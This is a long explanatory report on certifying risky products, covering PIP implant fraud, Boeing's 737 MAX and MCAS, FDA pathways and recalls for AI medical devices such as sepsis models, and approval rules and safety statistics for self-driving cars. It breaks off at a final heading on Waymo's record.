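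A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. In February 2021 the appeal court at Aix admitted 13,456 claimants, awarded each a first payment of €3,000, and rejected 6,205 others who could not show that they had the certified model. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that comparing gel purchases with implant production should have led to surprise visits, which would have revealed the hidden gel. Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV at fault, but only for a limited period, from September 2006 to April 2010 according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

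In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding of fault. But it struck down the order to compensate everyone with implants dating back to April 2001, because the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted the gap in purchases before November 2004. It sent the compensation question to a court in Lyon. Some women have won larger sums, including 13 who were awarded an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to carry out inspections the circumstances called for.

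The Schmitt test is circular, because a notified body must look harder only when it has evidence of a problem, and it may lack that evidence because it has not looked. The French judges avoided this problem by treating purchasing figures that the auditors had already reviewed as the evidence. The official French review was less confident that a closer look would have worked, and found no obvious reason to think that even an unexpected inspection would have been effective against such an elaborate fraud. However, PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew that auditors were coming, which supports the judges' view.

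### Stricter rules and too few assessors

The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and again in the Medical Devices Regulation, which it adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also make an unannounced visit and test samples. For the riskiest devices, auditors also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of finished products, a check PIP would have failed in 2004. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

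Becoming a notified body is also harder. Experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing each candidate, so one lenient country cannot approve a firm on its own. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

All existing notified bodies had to reapply, and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. About 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices because notified bodies lacked the time to reassess them, even though nobody had found the devices unsafe.

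In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate by May 2024. An implant certified under the old directive, which failed to stop PIP, can therefore still be on sale in late 2026. The number of notified bodies has since grown to around 50. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation, partly by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Stricter assessment needs more assessors, as the AI Act's legislators have also found, and lawmakers who raise the standard before there are enough assessors may have to extend the old certificates.

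### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each new airliner design, but it delegates some of the work to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer selects employees to check designs and sign off compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that taking back all delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8bn a year.

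The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Boeing also had to prove less for the MAX than it would have for an all-new aircraft. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and it approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending that certificate. A derivative design must generally meet current rules, but the manufacturer can rely on older ones for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting a newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. Under this exception, the FAA let Boeing keep the 737's old cockpit warning system, which did not list faults in order of urgency as modern systems do.

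Approving derivatives in this way is sound because decades of safe flight provide better evidence about a part than any laboratory can produce. But the method rewards manufacturers for describing changes as small. Airlines wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each aircraft if regulators required it. According to Boeing meeting notes from 2013, presenting the new flight-control software as a new function risked bringing more certification work and training.

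### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up and make the controls feel too light. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The first version was for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds.

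| | Early version | Version from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When it acted | Steep nose angle and high g-force together | Steep nose angle alone, including at low speed |
| Greatest tail movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What could set it off wrongly | Two kinds of sensor both giving high readings | One faulty nose-angle sensor |

The software could also act again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing concluded that the new version was no more hazardous and did not update the formal safety assessment it had sent to the FAA. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the officials who decided on pilot training did not. On the day Boeing's managers approved the expansion, its chief technical pilot for the MAX asked those officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

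Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but there is no sign that they told the agency. The FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in a 2019 review that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents; different officials had received information about different parts of it.

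### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off from Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should switch off the motor that moves the tail.

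The FAA reminded airlines of this procedure but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a sensor failed shortly after take-off. Its crew did switch off the motor but could not move the tail by hand at that speed. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

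China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe a day later and the United States on 13 March. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilot enough control to override it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the company's authorised representatives said they perceived undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

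Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at large manufacturers, and the manufacturers may not interfere with these employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. Before delegating certification of a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

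The law let the FAA keep delegating certification work to Boeing employees. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against these employees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to secure it. This was a production error in an approved design, so no design review would have caught it. The FAA capped Boeing's production and tightened its inspections, then in September 2025 let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual MAX aircraft.

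### Separating the causes

Fraud explains most of the PIP case but only part of the Boeing one. Mas set out to deceive auditors, and someone willing to lie can satisfy any paperwork requirement, much as Volkswagen later passed emissions tests by cheating. Surprise visits, random sampling and whistleblower protection are better defences against fraud than more paperwork. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and a judge dismissed the charge against the company in 2025 after a new agreement with prosecutors. Honest disclosure might have led to better training, but the decision to make MCAS rely on one sensor came from poor engineering judgment.

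The effect of payment is harder to show. PIP paid TÜV, and an auditor who makes unannounced visits and demands invoices may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. But French criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, and a public agency that took no fee for certifying PIP missed the fraud for just as long.

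Better evidence comes from an experiment published in 2013 by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment shows that the conflict of interest can corrupt audits on a large scale and that a regulator can fix it without employing the auditors itself. Because several things changed at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. The EU's device rules include repeat visits and sampling but not a central pool.

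Delegating certification work to Boeing would have been a problem even if nobody had felt pressure. Each task handed to Boeing left the FAA's engineers knowing less about the aircraft, until few of them understood how MCAS, the sensors and the pilots' training fitted together. To prevent this, a regulator should assess the novel and dangerous parts itself, which requires enough expertise to recognise them.

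Both products also changed after their assessment. PIP knew that its change was forbidden, but Boeing's engineers thought theirs was acceptable, which is likely to be the more common case. A duty to report important changes works only if the manufacturer recognises that a change is important, and Boeing had commercial reasons to think its change was not. Regulators could rely less on the manufacturer's judgment by setting numerical triggers for a new review, such as any increase in the software's control over an aircraft beyond that of the assessed version.

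### The record in favour of certification

Certified aviation remains very safe. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a co-author calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The figure for 1968–1977 was one per 350,000. Pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident also contributed to this record, but it still makes it hard to argue that delegated certification is unsafe in general.

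Grounding worked because the MAX could not fly without an approval that authorities could suspend. They did not have to prove fault in court or get Boeing's agreement, and they could keep the aircraft grounded until they were satisfied with the fix. No MAX has had a similar MCAS crash since. However, the FAA was slow to use this power, grounding the aircraft only after the second crash when it could have done so after the first.

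French authorities used the same kind of power against PIP within two weeks of the inspection, which stopped surgeons from fitting more of the implants. Boeing could repair a grounded aircraft with new software, but a woman who already had the implants needed another operation to remove them.

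## AI medical devices in the United States

Software that reads scans or predicts which patients will fall ill can count as a medical device under US law, and its maker then generally needs authorisation from the FDA, a public agency, to sell it. In Europe, makers go to a notified body instead. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) puts the total a year earlier at 1,451 and reports that, as of September, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI.

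### Three routes to market

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already legally on sale | That the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo | Low- and moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on sale | That general rules, plus any special rules the FDA writes for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
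| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |

Under the 510(k) route, the maker compares its product with an earlier device, called the predicate. The two are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended purpose and any technical differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker must support the comparison with tests, but can often run them on stored scans or records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the route does not require prospective testing on people, so many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation.

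FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the list in 2025, or 96%, had come through 510(k). Most of them do moderately risky jobs for which a predicate already exists. Each De Novo authorisation creates a new predicate that competitors can use, and the devices they clear can also serve as predicates. The FAA used similar reasoning when it approved the 737 MAX as a version of an older aircraft. The weakness of both methods is that a series of small changes can produce a design very different from the one that someone examined thoroughly.

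### Equivalence in practice

The FDA's April 2026 clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis warning tool shows how much two "equivalent" devices can differ. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the company chose as its predicate Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI sepsis tool the FDA had authorised.

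The ImmunoScore uses 22 measurements to produce a single risk score for a patient whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's tool uses 115 and keeps monitoring every adult in the emergency department or on the wards. In the clearance documents published by the FDA (2026), Bayesian Health argued that these differences did not change the intended purpose or raise different questions of safety, and the agency agreed.

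Bayesian Health tested the tool on 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals. It had decided beforehand that the tool should flag more than 80% of sepsis cases and leave more than 80% of the other stays unflagged, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The tool flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, so it missed the first target. It met the second by leaving 89.5% of the other stays unflagged. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the "totality of device performance".

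That decision is defensible because a useful tool can narrowly miss a target, but a target means less if the maker can miss it and still get clearance. The study also counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some correct flags may have come when doctors already knew about the sepsis. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, partly because just 3% of the stays involved sepsis. FDA received the application in March 2025, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, so the process took almost 14 months, but it put these figures on the public record before hospitals bought the cleared product.

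### Planning changes in advance

A maker must generally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that improves its software as it collects data could therefore have to file one for every retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what such a plan should contain. Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding.

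The maker first lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It also wants the maker to explain how often the changes will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended purpose.

Next the maker writes a protocol for each change, setting out where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests the new version has to pass and how users will learn about the update. The maker sets the pass marks before it has any results, so that the results can't influence them. It then assesses the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks.

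The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it cannot resolve a problem with the plan, it may authorise the device without a plan. After authorisation, the maker can carry out a listed change, run the agreed tests and release the new version without asking the FDA again. The maker must record what it did in its quality management system and should update the labelling as planned. If the new version fails a test or the maker could not follow the protocol, the maker will probably need to make a new submission before releasing the change.

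One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the maker will retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the percentages blank, so suppose the original model catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new model's detection rate to be at least 90%.

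The maker retrains the model and tests it on 400 new X-rays that show misplaced tubes. If the model catches 376 of them (94%), the confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 96%, and the maker can release the model if it also passes the plan's other tests. If the model catches 364 (91%), the interval starts at about 88%. The new model is probably still better than the old one, but the maker cannot use the plan to release it because it has not met the plan's criterion.

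Now suppose the maker trains the software on the same images to detect a collapsed lung as well, and it does this just as accurately as it checks feeding tubes. This change needs a new submission because the plan never mentioned it. The FDA has not considered what happens when the software misses a collapsed lung, or how radiologists will use the extra warning. The guidance gives similar pairs for other devices:

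| Device | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running it on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using images from a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining it to give fewer false alarms while still catching emergencies | Claiming that it can predict an emergency before it begins |
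| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining it for patients with a particular condition | Making that same change but testing it against a different reference standard |

Under a change plan, the maker and the regulator agree in advance which changes are acceptable, whereas Boeing decided on its own how significant its change to MCAS was. The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for changes the provider planned at the original assessment.

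The FDA does not check the results before each update, however, and says it does not intend to re-review those updates in the maker's next application. The maker therefore certifies its own updates under the plan, against criteria the FDA has approved. This makes the maker's quality management system more important, but the FDA's power to insist on a good one depends on the review route. It must refuse a plan submitted for premarket approval if the maker's manufacturing breaks the quality rules. Under 510(k), it can refuse on these grounds only if the failings could seriously endanger health. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can go to court to stop sales or seize the product.

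The law also limits how much devices can change along a chain of predicates. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with one the maker has since updated under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

### What recalls reveal

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices the agency had authorised. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or the removal of a product. Some devices had several recalls, so the researchers counted 182 recall events, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate earlier research had found for 510(k)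 devices in general.

The researchers also sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues conclude that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

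Lee and colleagues found an even stronger link with ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies have more customers who might notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

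A newer study gives weaker support for the link between clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies. But the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

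Neither study shows that requiring trials would prevent recalls, since makers that run trials may also be more careful in other ways. The low recall rates are not very reassuring either, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company recalls a device, and doctors reported only a fraction of the PIP implants that burst. A doctor can see a burst implant, but someone can detect a missed warning only by comparing the software's output with what happened to the patient.

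### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers in Michigan made that comparison for a tool that had never gone through FDA review. Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

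*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than one who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

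Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the sepsis cases) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an alert could help most.

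Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that the company's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A developer can therefore report good results honestly if it alone decides what counts as a correct answer.

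A later study of 77,000 adults suggests that the model looked accurate partly because it used traces of doctors' own suspicions, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Results also differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

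In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at all four.

| | First version | Second version |
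|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters that involved sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

To catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's settings could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saves lives.

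This episode is in some ways a success for review after release. Outsiders tested the product and published the results, and a better version followed. But the first major study appeared three years after release, and it depended on a university hospital that had the necessary data and staff. Hospitals were also free to ignore the findings. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

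FDA review might have exposed the weakness earlier, because the agency says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. In 2022 the agency said that software that calculates a patient's risk of a condition should count as a medical device, but by then Epic's model had been in use for four years. Both versions reached hospitals before the FDA authorised any AI sepsis tool.

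### Monitoring with a smaller agency

The FDA has considerable powers after a device goes on sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems for governing AI and rates the FDA's accountability as strong, citing the agency's published decisions, its power to order recalls and withdraw authorisation, and MAUDE, its database of reports about injuries and malfunctions. The rating is one analyst's judgment and concerns whether these mechanisms exist and function more than how many failures they catch.

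Adverse event reports work better for devices that break visibly than for software that misses a diagnosis. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA suggests that makers explain how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as reportable events, but this applies only to makers that want such a plan. Good results before sale do not guarantee good performance in use either. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" perform worse in varied real-world settings.

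The agency also lost about 21% of its workforce, more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads*. No separate figure is available for its device centre, where the government fired staff in February and April 2025. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reported that the February cuts shrank the teams that regulate AI and digital health. The centre issued 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. One of the 2025 documents was a draft on what makers of AI devices should include in their submissions.

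Even so, MedTech Dive reported that the centre was on track to meet its targets for review times. Device makers pay fees to the FDA in return for such targets, so an overstretched centre has good reason to protect its reviews and delay other work, such as monitoring, that has no comparable deadline. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of their 182 recall events were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, although these figures predate the cuts. The centre has strengthened one part of its post-market work by extending its early alerts about potentially high-risk recalls to all types of device.

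In the American system, monitoring after sale is probably weaker than review before it. Makers must submit evidence before sale, even if it is thin, but nobody routinely measures whether most AI devices still work as well once hospitals use them. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. This would give makers a strong reason to collect it, but Europe's experience with expiring certificates suggests that the FDA would need enough reviewers to read it on time.

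Wong and colleagues want each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients. Large hospitals can do this, but small ones have too few cases for a precise estimate. If a hospital sees 50 cases a year and the model catches 30, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 45% and 75%. A maker can pool results from all its customers and detect a decline in performance much sooner. Bayesian Health's clearance includes a plan to collect performance data for as long as the tool is on the market, investigate any decline and inform users.

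## Self-driving cars under self-certification and type approval

A robotaxi company can monitor its product more easily than a maker of hospital software can, because it usually owns the cars and records every trip. American regulators rely heavily on such monitoring, because car makers certify their own vehicles and no federal official has to approve how the software drives. In the European Union, an authority must approve the type of vehicle before it can go on the road.

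### Self-certification in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards for brakes, airbags, lights and other equipment. Manufacturers determine for themselves that their vehicles comply and certify this with a label on each one. NHTSA buys and tests some models, but only after they go on sale. The standards assume a human driver and do not measure whether software can drive. As of March 2026, there was still no federal regulation specific to automated driving, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can therefore meet every federal standard even if no one outside the company has examined how it drives. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which the law has traditionally limited to 2,500 vehicles per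 manufacturer a year.

NHTSA relies on information from vehicles already on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It can also investigate and demand data, and it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even in a vehicle that meets every standard. Makers usually start a recall before NHTSA orders one. For a robotaxi company, a recall often means updating the software in its own fleet.

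Some states add their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. To get a deployment permit, the maker must specify the roads and conditions its cars can handle and certify that it has tested the cars and considers them safe. The DMV still relies largely on the maker's word, but it can suspend the permit.

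### Type approval in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate within a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The system must obey local traffic rules and respond appropriately to road works and police officers. It must also be free of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service.

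Some of the requirements are exact. Suppose a slower car cuts in front of an automated one, which is closing on it at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second). The Commission assumes that the automated car needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The shortest time to collision at which it must still avoid a crash is then:

16.7 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 = 1.64 seconds

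The rule applies if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. An engineer can test this on a track and get a clear pass or fail.

Nobody can write such a formula for every situation on the road, so the maker has to supply most of the argument that its system is safe. It identifies the scenarios the car could meet, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and documents its tests and simulations. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses this argument and audits the maker's procedures for managing safety. It also checks whether the simulations are credible and runs its own tests of the most relevant scenarios. The process resembles a type examination combined with an audit of the maker's quality management system. After approval, the maker remains responsible for safety and must report how the system performs in service.

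Approval gives driverless vehicles only limited access to the European market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that they have depended on a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type in the EU per year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift this limit, starting with automated parking at no more than 30 km/h. Member states can still regulate where and how driverless vehicles operate. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026), companies were only launching trials in several European capitals in 2026, while robotaxis were already booming in the United States and China. Approval rules are unlikely to be the only reason Europe is behind, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and began at home.

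### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* describes separate votes on identical requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, the rules are UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries in this agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a maker can sell an approved vehicle in all of them without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The United States can therefore adopt the technical requirements and still let makers certify their own vehicles.

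The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The maker must show this in a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The maker must also run an audited safety management system and monitor the cars after release. According to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass marks.

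This approach suits a technology whose hazards nobody can list in full, but it leaves a lot to each authority's judgment, and under the 1958 agreement a maker needs to convince only one authority. A similar dispute had already arisen within the EU over Tesla's hands-off driving feature, which still requires human supervision. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), by the road safety campaign group ETSC, objected that a single national approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities across Europe. Shared guidance could make authorities more consistent, but experts were still refining it for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

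The secretary of the working party behind the rules told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, although UN News had earlier reported that they would do so only about a month after the vote. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

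### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Before approving a car, an authority might want proof that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Simple statistics show how much driving this would take. Suppose the car has a probability *p* of causing a death in any given mile. If every mile is independent, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is tiny. If this probability is 5% or less, a car that dangerous would rarely achieve a clean record. A clean record therefore rules out a death rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence when:

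*n* ≥ ln(20) / *p*, or roughly 3 / *p*

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. It found that a test would require 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths to nearly 580 million.

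Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to support stronger claims, and did the same for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
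| The measured rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same arithmetic underlies proposals for statistical certificates of AI systems, and it applies to the EU's approval rules. The Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative limit, though makers may use another measure. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 million hours without a death. If a maker registered 1,500 cars at the start of each year and ran each for ten hours a day, it would reach that total late in the third year. The limit on registrations reduces the number of people exposed to an unproven system but also slows the collection of evidence that the system is safe.

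Most of the evidence therefore has to come from deployment. Every mile a test fleet drives costs money, whereas robotaxi fares help cover the cost of driving. Private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China reached a combined 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. A fleet of that size would cover 275 million miles in about two months under Kalra and Paddock's assumptions about speed and operating hours.

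Simulation can help before release because engineers can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, but they have to think of the situation and model it accurately. Kalra and Paddock concluded that even with such methods, it might be impossible to establish safety before public use. They recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary also published by RAND, weighs the risks of releasing cars that do not yet drive as well as people. Early release might help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but the public reaction to a bad crash could also halt the industry.

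### What Waymo's record shows

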